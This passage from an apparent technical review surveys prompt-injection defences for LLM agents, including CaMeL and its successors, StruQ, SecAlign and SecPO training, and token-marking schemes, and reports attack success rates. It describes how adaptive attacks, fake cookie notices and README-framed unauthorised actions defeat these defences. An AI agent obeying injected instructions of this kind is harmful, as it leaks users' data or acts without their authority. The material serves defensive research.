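The token travels in an HTTP header, so text in the model's input can't alter it. But, like a tool's schema, the token doesn't show who prompted a call. If the token covers sending email, the server will also accept an email call prompted by the outsider. If it lacks that scope, the server will refuse, but the specification then recommends that the client ask the user for wider permissions, so an injected call could lead to another approval request.

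Authorisation is optional in MCP, as it was in the previous edition (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Servers that run on the user's own computer usually take their credentials from the local environment instead. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts the protocol, says the July 2026 revision introduced no fundamentally new authorisation concepts.

### Combinations of tools that allow data theft

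Tools that are safe separately can be dangerous together. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, identifies three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent:

- The agent has access to private data.
- It reads content that an attacker could have written.
- It can communicate with the outside world.

The mail agent meets all three conditions, and removing any one of them would prevent the theft. External communication is the easiest to overlook, because it includes much more than sending email. An agent can leak data by loading an image from a web address that contains the data, or by giving the user a link to click.

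Someone who approves tools one at a time can miss a dangerous combination. Willison criticises MCP for encouraging users to mix tools from different sources, but a single source can also provide such a combination. For example, GitHub's official MCP server could read public issues, which anyone can write, and could also access private code and publish text in pull requests. A useful check therefore has to consider everything the agent can do and what it has already read. The harness could switch off all tools that can send data out once the agent has opened both a private file and a stranger's email.

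Willison's conditions cover only data theft, but an agent that reads strangers' emails and can delete files could do serious harm without sending any data out. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Willison (2025) reviews a paper with a stricter rule: once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action.

### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

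Google DeepMind's CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", applies a similar principle. Debenedetti and colleagues introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It builds on Willison's dual-LLM design, in which a privileged model plans the work and a quarantined model reads untrusted text.

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the system with a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder about a meeting:

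1. *Plan.* The privileged model reads the user's request, which CaMeL treats as trusted. It writes a program in a restricted version of Python that fetches the email, extracts the address and sends the reminder.
2. *Fetch.* CaMeL's interpreter runs the program and stores the email in a variable. The privileged model never sees the contents.
3. *Extract.* The quarantined model reads the email. It has no tools, and its answer must have the form of an email address.
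4. *Tag.* The interpreter attaches capabilities to each value. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT*, these are tags that record where the value came from and who may read it. The address came from the email, so it counts as untrusted too.
5. *Check.* Before sending the reminder, the interpreter runs a policy function on the call, its arguments and their tags. If the recipient isn't a trusted address, the system can ask the user for approval.

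The plan fixes the control flow, meaning which tools run and in what order, before any model reads the email. Untrusted data can influence which of the plan's existing branches runs, but it can't add a new one. If the user only wants a summary, the plan contains no forwarding step, and the outsider can at most spoil the summary.

The reminder task shows why a fixed plan isn't enough. A malicious email could make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The plan would be unchanged, and the original dual-LLM design would send the message to the attacker. CaMeL's tags are meant to catch this. If the program computes a value z from x and y, then

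sources(z) = sources(x) ∪ sources(y)

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

A policy can require that the recipient's address come from a trusted source. For outgoing data, a common policy allows the program to send a value z to a set of recipients R only if R ⊆ readers(z), where readers(z) is the set of people allowed to read z. If only the user and two colleagues may read a file, the interpreter blocks any attempt to send it to an outsider, whatever instructions the email contains.

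### What CaMeL stops and what it costs

Tallam and Miller give CaMeL's original completion rate on AgentDojo as 67%. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that two injections succeeded in the original evaluation. In one, the user had told the agent to follow the payment instructions in a document, which the attacker had changed. CaMeL's threat model excludes this case. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and the benchmark counted the quotation as a successful attack.

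Later runs with different models and adapted code completed fewer tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but that CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each, with and without the policy checks. The table counts only the attacked runs that finished.

| Model | Policy checks | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
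|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 1 of 240 | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | On | 0 of 231 | 37.5% |
| MiMo-v2.5 | Off | 4 of 382 | 70.8% |
| MiMo-v2.5 | On | 0 of 357 | 37.5% |

The fixed plan alone stopped nearly all the attacks. In 97 of the 144 pairings of a task with an attack, the attacker needed a call that the plan for the user's task would never contain. A tool list chosen in advance would probably stop many of the same attacks. The policy checks stopped the few that remained but nearly halved the number of completed tasks, because some tasks require actions that the policies forbid. For instance, paying a bill may require the agent to use payment details from an untrusted file.

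Protections may reduce an agent's usefulness less in products that already ask for approval. Kolluri and colleagues note that published comparisons usually run the unprotected agent as though a user had approved every call, but give the protected agent no approvals. In practice, when a call fails a policy check, the system could ask the user to approve it instead of ending the task.

Researchers have also tried to reduce the cost by changing the design:

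- *Earlier checks.* Nikolaou and colleagues test the whole plan before any tool runs. If a plan would disconnect a computer from the network without the required approval, their system finds the path that breaks the rule and asks the model to repair the plan.
- *Optional reading.* *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* presents Fides, which can hide untrusted data from its planner. The planner can choose to read the data, but the harness then restricts what it may do afterwards.
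- *Endorsement in the plan.* Garby and colleagues built an agent, Randori, that can mark selected untrusted data as trusted when it writes its plan, before it has read anything. With GPT-5.2 it completed 75% of the banking tasks with its checks always on.

Across three models, attacks on Randori succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to follow payment instructions in a file that the attacker had replaced. A record of provenance cannot settle such a case, because the user did authorize the agent to follow the file's instructions.

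The drop in task completion also varies with the tasks. *PACE* (2026), another system that checks provenance, reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 37.4% to zero, but task completion fell from 76.8% to 67.2%. On a second benchmark, AgentDyn, completion fell from 66.7% to 33.3%.

### Attacks that stay within the rules

An attacker who can't add a step to an agent's plan may be able to exploit one that is already there. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen, and kept up to 57% of frontier models' performance. The planner has to prepare for events it can't see, such as a cookie notice on a website. An attacker can put a fake cookie notice in an advertisement. The quarantined model then reports a notice, and the agent clicks on the advertisement, even though every action it takes was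 in the plan. Policies are hard to write for such agents because a click can do anything from logging in to deleting data, depending on what is under the pointer.

CaMeL's tags can also miss a flow of information. In a simplified version of an example from Garby and colleagues, a program sets a variable to "true" and changes it to "false" only if the user's bank balance is low. CaMeL tags the variable as secret if the change happens. Otherwise, the variable remains public, even though its value reveals that the balance is high. Tallam and Miller add that how many times a loop runs, whether an error occurs, or how long a step takes can leak information in similar ways.

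CaMeL also assumes that the user's request is safe. If the user pastes a stranger's article into the request, the privileged model reads all of it, including any injected instruction. Someone also has to write and maintain a policy for each tool, which Tallam and Miller expect to become unmanageable in organisations with hundreds of tools.

Enforced checks may give little protection to an agent whose main tool is a command line. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted CaMeL for such agents, along with Progent, a system that limits tool calls to the least privilege needed. Neither adaptation measurably reduced attack success across five models. The result applies only to these adaptations, but the difficulty may be more general because a single command-line tool can read, delete and send files, and permission to use it leaves open which of these the agent will do.

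### When the record of provenance is wrong

Role labels can help a harness decide what to permit, but only if they correctly record where the text came from. In August 2026, *When Context Gets Root* reported that coding harnesses can relabel text at a higher level of authority when they rebuild a model's context. A permission check that relies on such a label could treat text from someone else as the user's consent.

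Provenance can also be lost when one secure agent sends a request to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave a coordinating agent, a database agent and a messaging agent their own copies of CaMeL. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack, and the researchers had placed an injection in the database. The coordinating and database agents kept to their plans, but the coordinating agent inserted the summary into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as trusted and planned an extra step that emailed the applicants' details to the attacker. Garby and colleagues found a related flaw inside CaMeL's interpreter, where inserting an untrusted value into text could make it count as trusted.

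Peters-Gill and colleagues' solution, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool result. Tool results travel as variables that keep their tags. The receiving agent's planner can refer to these variables by name but can't read their contents.

They tested five models on 949 attacked cases each. The average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with a separate copy of CaMeL for each agent, and zero with multi-CaMeL. All the attacks that succeeded against the separate copies had crossed from one agent to another as trusted text. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so the benchmark is probably too easy to show how the newest models would handle an attacker who adapts.

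On a separate set of industrial tasks, giving each agent its own CaMeL reduced task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the reductions were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Most of the reduction therefore came from planning without seeing the data, and keeping provenance intact between agents added comparatively little.

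## Ways of marking trust in the model's input

An enforced check can stop the mail agent from forwarding a file, but it can't protect the summary. If the outsider's email tells the agent to leave out a deadline, the agent can do so without making any call that a harness could block. Some model has to read the email, so researchers have tried to mark untrusted text in a way the model itself will respect. They have put the mark in the prompt, the training examples, the vector for each token, and the numbers that encode position.

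### Delimiters and spotlighting

Spotlighting, a method from Microsoft, needs no access to the model's weights. The developer puts delimiters around part of the input and adds an instruction on how to treat it. For the mail agent, the delimiters could surround each email, with an instruction to treat the text inside only as material to summarise. A related method, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The only overhead of either method is some extra tokens.

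Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested spotlighting and prompt sandwiching on the AgentDojo benchmark. The benchmark's fixed attack texts succeeded as little as 1% of the time. The researchers then used an adaptive attack, in which a language model proposed variations of an injection, software scored them by how the defended agent responded, and the best ones became the starting point for the next round. This attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against each defence. In a public competition with over 500 participants, people found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on prompt sandwiching.

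One injection defeated prompt sandwiching by presenting the attacker's tool calls as a required step in the user's task. Repeating the user's request doesn't help against this, because following the injection looks like progress on that request.

### StruQ and a separate role for data

StruQ, a 2024 method from the University of California, Berkeley, adds training to the delimiters. It has three parts:

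1. The application puts the trusted instruction and the untrusted data in separate messages, with reserved tokens as delimiters.
2. A filter removes any text in the data that spells one of those delimiters.
3. Fine-tuning uses examples whose data contains an instruction taken from another example, sometimes after a fake reply. The training target is the answer to the original instruction.

*Instructional Segment Embedding* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested the delimiters and the training separately on Llama 2 13B. The attacks tried to make the model write the word "hacked". Familiar attacks put the injection at the end of the data, as in training, while rearranged attacks put text at both the beginning and the end. The last column shows how often a judge preferred the model's ordinary answers to those of a reference model. The rows for segment embeddings show Wu and colleagues' own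 method, described below.

| Training examples | Mark | Familiar attacks | Rearranged attacks | Answers preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Plain text | 49.2% | 52.9% | 72.8% |
| Ordinary | Reserved delimiters | 49.4% | 49.3% | 72.7% |
| Ordinary | Segment embeddings | 33.7% | 38.9% | 72.1% |
| With injections | Plain text | 7.7% | 19.5% | 73.4% |
| With injections | Reserved delimiters | 0.8% | 17.1% | 72.3% |
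| With injections | Segment embeddings | 0.2% | 9.7% | 73.8% |

With ordinary training, reserved delimiters were hardly better than plain text. Training on injected examples helped much more, but some of the protection depended on where the injection appeared. With reserved delimiters, the attack success rate rose from 0.8% to 17.1% when the attacks were rearranged.

Nasr and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an attacker model against StruQ, and the attacker succeeded in every case they tested. Most of its attacks imitated a system prompt in ordinary words, so a filter for delimiters doesn't catch them.

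### SecAlign and Meta-SecAlign

StruQ trains the model to give the right answer. SecAlign, a later method from some of the same researchers, also trains it to avoid the wrong one. In one example, the user's instruction is "Given a dish name, provide a recipe", and the data is "Omelette. What are the origins of yoga?" The preferred response is an omelette recipe, and the rejected response is an answer about yoga.

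SecAlign uses a standard method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). Let x be the input with the injection, y₊ the preferred response and y₋ the rejected one. The loss is

L = −log σ( β log [π(y₊ | x) / π₀(y₊ | x)] − β log [π(y₋ | x) / π₀(y₋ | x)] )

where π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy of the original model, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The loss falls as the model makes the preferred response more likely, relative to the original model, and the rejected one less likely. The constant β controls how closely training keeps the model to the original.

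*Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) found that SecAlign training could make an agent much worse at ordinary tasks. Llama 3.3 70B completed 59.8% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks before the training and 6.2% after. SecAlign's training examples always put the injection at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore an instruction at the end of the input, whoever wrote it. When a user asked a model trained this way to read a landlord's notice and adjust a rent payment, it returned an empty reply.

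Meta-SecAlign puts about half of the injections at the beginning of the data. Randomising the position alone raised task completion on AgentDojo from 15.5% to 84.5%. Meta-SecAlign also takes both responses from the original model instead of an older dataset, so that training doesn't change the model's style unnecessarily.

With both changes, the attack success rate for Llama 3.3 70B fell from 14.7% to 1.9% on AgentDojo and from 53.8% to 0.5% on InjecAgent. The largest loss on eight measures of usefulness was 2.7 percentage points, on web navigation. The modified model completed more AgentDojo tasks than the original, apparently because it failed to call a tool or got stuck in a loop less often. The researchers couldn't explain this improvement, and it didn't happen with the other models they tested.

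A model trained to ignore instructions in data might also become worse at working with them. Chen and colleagues tested this by asking the trained model to rewrite commands without carrying them out. It did so correctly 78.9% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the original model.

The low attack success rates rose under adaptive attacks. One attack that uses the model's weights to search for an effective suffix succeeded 47.1% of the time against the defended model, compared with 98.1% against the undefended one. Nasr and colleagues used a search that doesn't need the weights and raised the success rate on AgentDojo from 2% to 96%.

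### Marking every token

A delimiter marks only the edge of a message, and Wu and colleagues argue that its influence is likely to fade over a long document. Their segment embeddings mark every token instead. If the token at position m has id xₘ and segment hₘ, the model receives the vector

eₘ = E_token[xₘ] + E_segment[hₘ]

The segment is 0 for system text, 1 for user text, 2 for data and 3 for the model's own output. The model learns one vector for each segment, which adds only 16,384 numbers to an 8-billion-parameter Llama. The word "forward" then has a different vector in the outsider's email than in the user's request. The software sets the segment from the message list, so nothing the outsider types can change it.

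Segment embeddings raised average robust accuracy, the share of attacks that fail, by up to 15.75 percentage points on the benchmark in the table above. The gain reached 18.68 points on a second benchmark, which also included harmful requests and attempts to extract the system prompt. The quality of ordinary answers stayed about the same or improved. Two of the three models trained for the second benchmark became slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests, while the third became less likely to. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the method gives limited protection against adaptive attacks.

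Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, rotate the vectors of data tokens instead of adding something to them:

e = E[x] if the token is part of an instruction

e = R · E[x] if the token is part of the data

The fixed rotation R splits each data token's vector into pairs of numbers and turns every pair (a, b) into (−b, a). A token's vector as data is therefore at a right angle to its vector as an instruction. The rotation preserves the lengths of the data vectors and the angles between them, so data tokens keep their original relationships to one another. The method adds no trainable parameters, but the model still needs fine-tuning to work with the rotated vectors.

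The researchers trained six models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on ordinary examples that contained no attacks. They compared ASIDE with models that had reserved delimiters and a prompt explaining which text was data. The table shows average attack success rates.

| Indirect injection test | Delimiters and prompt | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text tasks | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, code tasks | 15.3% | 8.8% |
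| StruQ, familiar attacks | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| StruQ, rearranged attacks | 45% | 36% |

The benefit depended heavily on the model. On the familiar StruQ attacks, the rate fell from 47.0% to 8.1% for Qwen3 8B but only from 43.3% to 41.3% for Llama 3.1 8B. Usefulness changed little, except that Mistral 7B did worse on one of the two measures.

Zverev and colleagues also tested segment embeddings and found almost no average benefit on these four tests. The two studies' results differ even for the same model, Llama 2 13B, trained on versions of the same dataset. Segment embeddings reduced the success of familiar attacks by 15.8 points in Wu and colleagues' experiment and by 1.1 points in Zverev and colleagues' experiment. The gain may therefore depend on details of the training or the prompt.

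Differences inside the models could help explain why ASIDE did better. In Llama 3.1 8B, a simple classifier could perfectly separate instruction tokens from data tokens at the first layer with either ASIDE or segment embeddings. In later layers, ASIDE kept the two kinds of token further apart, while the classifier's accuracy with segment embeddings fell to about what it was with ordinary delimiters.

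Another experiment showed that the rotation affects behaviour. Zverev and colleagues changed only the injected words, giving them the vectors of instructions, and the model followed the injection almost twice as often. But the model still followed some injections with the rotation. The ASIDE tests also used fixed attacks and single-turn conversations, and Nasr and colleagues tested neither ASIDE nor segment embeddings, so these results are weak evidence about protection against a determined attacker.

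### A gap in the position numbers

Wang and colleagues, whose experiments on role separation found that models relied on closeness to the start of the text, proposed marking roles through the numbers that encode each token's position. If the system message ends at position k, their method changes position i to

p(i) = i if i ≤ k

p(i) = i + d if i > k

The order within each message stays the same, but the user's text appears to start much further away. The researchers chose a gap d of 512 for Llama 3 8B and 256 for Gemma 2 9B, and fine-tuned both models with the new numbers. The table shows the share of attacks that each model resisted after training on the same harmless examples.

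| Attack | Llama, ordinary positions | Llama, with gap | Gemma, ordinary positions | Gemma, with gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf, summarisation | 90% | 85% | 99% | 99% |
| Gandalf, ignore instructions | 86% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| TensorTrust, extract the prompt | 33% | 62% | 70% | 92% |
| TensorTrust, force access | 33% | 37% | 37% | 50% |

The gap helped most with attempts to extract the system prompt and made Llama slightly worse on one test. It had little effect on ordinary use. Llama's accuracy at checking real passwords was 96% with the gap and 98% without it.

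However, a position number is ambiguous, because the first word of a user's message may have the same number as a word 500 tokens into a long system message. The experiments also used only one system message followed by one user message. A mail agent switches many times between the user, its own tool calls and other people's emails, so it would need a rule for where to put each gap and how large to make it.

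### Training against adaptive attacks

Tests that use fixed attacks miss a lot of what real attackers do. In *SoK*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) classified thousands of prompt injections from public datasets by construction technique. They found that widely used agent benchmarks cover only some of these techniques, and that adaptive attackers favour those the benchmarks underrepresent.

Nasr and colleagues drew a lesson from earlier work on image classifiers. Training on a fixed set of attacks had failed there, and only training that searched for new attacks as it went along had produced meaningful robustness. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, applied this to prompt injection in October 2026. For each training example, their method works as follows:

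1. Add an injection to the data, as in Meta-SecAlign.
2. Have an attacker model propose eight new versions of the injection.
3. Run the current version of the defended model on each, and have a judge model score how far it followed the injection.
4. Keep the best version and repeat, for 30 rounds and 240 attempts in total.
5. Train on the strongest injection found.

They also changed the loss. SecAlign's loss compares the model with the original model's behaviour on the injected input. The original often follows injections, so this comparison holds back the training. An ideal model would respond to an injected input exactly as the original responds to the same input without the injection. The researchers add the injections themselves, so they have the clean version of every input and can use it in the comparison:

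L = −log σ( β log [π(y₊ | x_injected) / π₀(y₊ | x_clean)] − β log [π(y₋ | x_injected) / π₀(y₋ | x_clean)] )

For each example, this moves the model's weights in the same direction as the old loss would. The change is larger when the injection had more effect on the original model, so training concentrates on those examples.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the search for attacks took 18 hours on 16 high-end chips. The researchers reused the resulting injections to train the larger Qwen3.6-27B. The table compares attack success rates for that model. SEP is a set of short tasks with an unrelated instruction hidden in the data, and DTaP contains more realistic agent tasks with strong fixed attacks.

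| Test on Qwen3.6-27B | Undefended | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, fixed attacks | 26.9% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo, up to 800 adaptive attempts | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |
| SEP, up to 800 adaptive attempts | 100.0% | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| SEP, attacker trained by reinforcement learning | 98.1% | 94.0% | 1.8% |
| DTaP | 50.8% | 45.9% | 7.6% |

On the adaptive SEP test, training on the stronger attacks alone reduced the attack success rate from 93.7% to 60.9%, and adding the new loss reduced it further to 13.3%. The trained model completed 90.7% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, compared with 89.7% before training.

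Attacks succeeded in seven of the 80 cases (8.8%) in the adaptive AgentDojo test. The AgentDojo runs also repeated the user's request after untrusted text, a technique called prompt sandwiching, so the results reflect the combined effect of SecPO and sandwiching. The median cost of a successful attack rose from $2.56 to $13.20, which is still cheap if the target is valuable.

SecPO also helped against attacks that a permission check would miss. In one DTaP case, a medical agent received an injected instruction to give a plausible but wrong diagnosis, which involves no forbidden tool call. Meta-SecAlign's model gave a wrong diagnosis, and SecPO's model gave the correct one. Across 481 cases in which the injection resembled the user's task, the attack success rate was 55.1% for Meta-SecAlign's model and 12.3% for SecPO's.

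Like the attack that defeated prompt sandwiching, the attacks that still worked often presented an unauthorised action as a necessary part of the user's task. For example, a user asked an agent to repair a Python installation, and the project's README claimed that the tests also required a new file with weak cryptography. The agent repaired the installation and also created and ran the file. In 75 of the 140 successful DTaP attacks, the agent also completed the user's task, so the user might not have noticed anything wrong.

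SecPO trains the model to disregard every instruction in the data. OpenAI's Model Spec allows an agent to follow a README when the user wants it to. That requires a more selective rule, and Chen, Peng and colleagues say no one can yet reliably train a model to follow one. They turned reasoning off for their main experiments. A separate method for reasoning models improved when they used SecPO's injections to train it, and the attack success rate on DTaP with reasoning on fell from 48.4% to 15.5%.

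### Making the model rely on the mark

Even if an outsider can't forge a mark, the model may not use it. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, reserved delimiters made almost no difference until the training included injections. In Ye and colleagues' role-confusion experiments, the role probe still classified text that sounded like a user as user text, even inside genuine tool markers.

Training often doesn't penalise a model for ignoring the trust marker. In ordinary conversations, the style and position of text usually agree with its marker, so a model that relies on either can predict the training answers as well as one that relies on the marker.

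Mismatched examples could change this. Suppose the training data contains the sentence "Forward the file to Anna" twice. In a user message, the correct response is a tool call. In an email that the user wants summarised, the correct response is a summary and no call. The wording is the same, so the model needs some other information to get both right. If r is the role of a passage and s is everything about it that an attacker can control, the training data should ideally satisfy

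P(r | s) = P(r)

so that wording, style and placement reveal nothing about the role.

There is some evidence that balancing the cues in training data helps. When Wang and colleagues trained Llama on examples with swapped system and user messages, its resistance to attempts to force access rose from 33% to 72%. The position gap raised it only to 37%. Meta-SecAlign's random placement fixed a similar problem. But researchers can only balance the cues they think of, and Wang and colleagues expect models to keep learning others, so they argue for strengthening the mark itself as well.

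A model that relies on markers is also easier to fool with forged ones. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) shows this with a toy model of conversations that include tool use. After training on clean conversations, the model resisted forged structure but was fooled by misleading content. When the researchers added examples of misleading content with correct responses, the model learned to resist the content but became vulnerable to forged structure. Training of this kind therefore needs a tokenizer that keeps reserved ids out of untrusted text, or a mark that no text can produce, such as ASIDE's rotation.

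Mismatched examples could also teach a model to ignore style when it needs style to recognize an injection. If a user pastes in an article without quotation marks, any injection in the article also gets the user's mark. A model trained to trust only the mark would follow the injection, so the training data would also need examples of pasted text that is correctly marked as user input but wasn't written by the user.

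## How hard the present conventions are to change

Before a mail agent could reliably tell the outsider's email from the user's request, application developers, API providers and model developers might all have to change something. They may hesitate because the present formats are locked in, meaning that people keep using a format because leaving it costs too much, even if they would choose a different one today. Lock-in can have several causes:

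- *Switching costs*: someone has to retrain a model or rewrite software.
- *Compatibility*: a format is more useful when other people's tools support it, so nobody gains by leaving alone.
- *Trained habits*: models have learned from their training data to respond to the existing labels.

A weak format can also stay in use through neglect, when somebody could replace it with little effort but hasn't. Neglect is easier to fix, since it takes only a decision by whoever maintains the format.

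### The JSON interface

Compatibility matters most where applications send messages to a model. OpenAI's Chat Completions API accepts a list of messages with roles, and many other companies copied it so that software written for OpenAI's models would also work with theirs. It spread so widely that Willison had hoped for a common standard based on it (*Open Responses*, 2026). Hugging Face's *Open Responses* (2026) reports that much of the ecosystem still used this format in January 2026, although it suits turn-by-turn chat better than agents.

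That month OpenAI launched Open Responses, a public specification based on its newer Responses API. Model providers already used the same building blocks, such as messages and tool calls, but each encoded them differently. Open Responses' *Specification* defines a common set of "items" for them, and providers can add their own item types if they prefix them with the provider's name. Masiero's *Open Responses* lists Hugging Face, Nvidia, LM Studio, Ollama, OpenRouter and Vercel among the launch partners. Willison expected OpenRouter alone to make almost every existing model available through the protocol. The Open Responses website now also lists AWS, Databricks and Red Hat as contributors.

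This is fairly good evidence of lock-in, because the main candidate to replace one OpenAI interface was another. A developer quoted in InfoQ's *Open Responses Specification Enables Unified Agentic LLM Workflows* called this "slightly ironic, but practical". In October the Agentic AI Foundation (2026), which also hosts MCP, announced that OpenAI had contributed Open Responses to it. Under the project's *Technical Charter* (2026), a steering committee of maintainers decides by majority vote when it can't reach consensus. But the charter's mission statement still describes the specification as "built on the OpenAI Responses API", and amending the charter requires approval from two-thirds of the committee and from the project's legal parent.

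However, systems can support other interfaces alongside a popular one. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock expands API support and introduces Cross Region Inferencing* (2026), customers have been able to reach the same GPT-5.6 models through Responses, Chat Completions or Amazon's own Converse API since August 2026. Ollama, which runs models locally, also supports Anthropic's API. Adapters hide many of the remaining differences. Agno's *Standardize model integrations with OpenAI Responses API compatibility* (2026) describes how an agent framework added support for the new Responses interface without breaking existing applications.

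An adapter between two interfaces can carry only the information that both have fields for. If a new interface let developers mark an email as untrusted, an adapter that translated the request into Chat Completions would drop the mark or turn it into ordinary text. An old interface can therefore limit the information about trust that a model receives, even when switching models is easy.

Adding a field is easy. Open Responses' *Changelog* (2026) lists only two releases, and the April release added an optional "phase" field to assistant messages, which separates commentary from final answers much as Harmony's channels do. Maintainers could add a provenance field in the same way, so its absence looks more like neglect than the result of a format that is hard to change. Getting applications to fill it in correctly would be harder. In January, Willison pointed out that the project had tests for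 servers but none for the client software that writes the requests.

### Templates

No single chat template has become standard. Between them, the five models in *Know When To Fold 'Em* (2026) use ChatML, Llama 3's headers, simple tags, brackets, and plain "User" and "Assistant" labels. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes ChatML as an early attempt to standardise message formatting, since followed by many alternatives. The formats are still similar enough for some attacks to carry over. Chang and colleagues found that attacks written in Qwen3's template succeeded in 21.4% of InjecAgent cases on average against models from other families.

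Applications seldom need to know which template a model uses, because the renderer can apply different templates to the same message list. *Beyond Token Alignment* (2026) uses this for distillation between model families, in which a student model writes replies and a teacher model from another family scores them. It keeps one structured conversation and renders it with each model's own template, with separate rules for the tokens that end a reply. OpenAI could similarly move from ChatML to Harmony and add a developer role without every application having to write new role markers.

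People who build on a finished model have less freedom, since they inherit its template along with its weights. *The Future of Facts* (2026) first fine-tuned instruction-tuned models on plain sentences, but the models became much worse at following instructions. It then went back to the inherited template and wrapped every training sentence in a user message.

*Dialogue Injection Attack* (2025) tested switching a finished model to a different template. The researchers collected Gemma 2 2B's own answers to 10,000 prompts, put them in Llama 3's template and fine-tuned Gemma on them for one pass. Its score on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers, fell from 41.2 to 28.8. The researchers concluded that developers can't easily change a finished model's template. But this was a short training run on a small model, and some of the loss may have come from the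 fine-tuning itself.

More training can recover the performance a model loses to a mismatched template. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a small Qwen mathematics model in three formats. Its average score on five benchmarks was 33.1% with no template, 24.2% with Qwen's and 7.9% with one from DeepSeek. After reinforcement learning on suitable questions, it scored about 40% with all three. When the template was badly matched, training on a narrow set of questions left the model with a lower score.

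Changing a chat template is easier for some developers than for others. A large developer already runs extensive post-training for each new model and can include a new template in it, but a volunteer who fine-tunes a downloaded model on a few thousand examples has good reason to keep the old one.

### The vocabulary

New reserved tokens need little room. The tokenizer in the *1.5-Pints Technical Report* (2024) contained markers for five chat formats and left 49 empty slots for others. Giving a new token a useful vector is harder. In the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), two models received new markers for assistant messages, reasoning and tool calls. Random starting vectors for these markers worked in the smaller model but made training unstable in the larger one.

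To fix this, the developers started each marker's vector at the average of the vectors for the ordinary tokens that spell it. They then trained only the model's input vectors and output layer for 100 steps before continuing as usual. This gave them the most stable training and the fewest badly formatted tool calls early on. A hundred steps is a tiny part of training a large model, so the vocabulary is not much of an obstacle to a new format.

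Keeping the present markers out of untrusted text is even easier, because the nameless tokenization of Yang and colleagues needs no retraining. Most tokenizers still let a stranger type a working role marker, which is the clearest case of neglect in the interface.

### What models learn before instruction tuning

Trained habits are harder to judge because developers seldom publish their pretraining data. Some evidence suggests that models learn about chat from this data. Lin, who released a demonstration for talking to base models, found that the base version of Llama 3 8B often said OpenAI had built it, which suggests that its data included conversations with ChatGPT or text about ChatGPT. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5's base models answered every test question directly without any template, and they suspect that Qwen trained the models on questions joined to their answers. DeepSeek-V3's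 base model was the least likely to answer directly.

Models may have learned some of their habit of refusing harmful requests from text that predates ChatGPT. *Base LLMs refuse too* reports that Pythia 12B, which was trained on the Pile, a dataset released in 2020, refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt labelled the speakers "User" and "Assistant". With a longer introduction about a polite and helpful assistant, the model refused every harmful request, although it often wrote nonsense and the post classes many of these responses as "incompetent refusals".

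These results concern plain labels and the general question-and-answer pattern, and they don't show that base models understand reserved markers. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) found that the Qwen3-1.7B base model produced gibberish when prompted in its own family's chat format, and concluded that the format comes from post-training. That agrees with Zhan and colleagues' finding that reserved markers gave attackers no meaningful advantage in base models.

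The developers of *Olmo 3* (2025) tested what happens when a model meets the markers earlier. They added chat data to mid-training, a stage between pretraining and instruction tuning that uses a smaller, selected set of text, and compared three ways to format it:

| Format of the chat data | GSM8K, school mathematics | CruxEval, predicting what code does |
|---|---|---|
| No template or reserved tokens | 49.43 | 32.89 |
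| Template written as ordinary text | 46.02 | 29.65 |
| Template with reserved tokens | 0 | 18.91 |

The model trained with reserved tokens kept writing them in its responses, so the scoring software often couldn't find the answer, though the model may still have been able to do the math. The developers removed the template, separated messages with blank lines and saved the reserved tokens for instruction tuning.

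Other projects teach the model a format earlier, during mid-training or pretraining. *EngGPT2* (2026) put all its mid-training data in its own chat template. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) used Qwen3's template for its reasoning examples and trained the model to predict the system and user text as well as the assistant's. *It's All Training* (2026) included instruction following and answer formats in a synthetic pretraining corpus, so that the model needs no separate stage to learn them. If early format training becomes common, developers may have to undo more training when they change a format.

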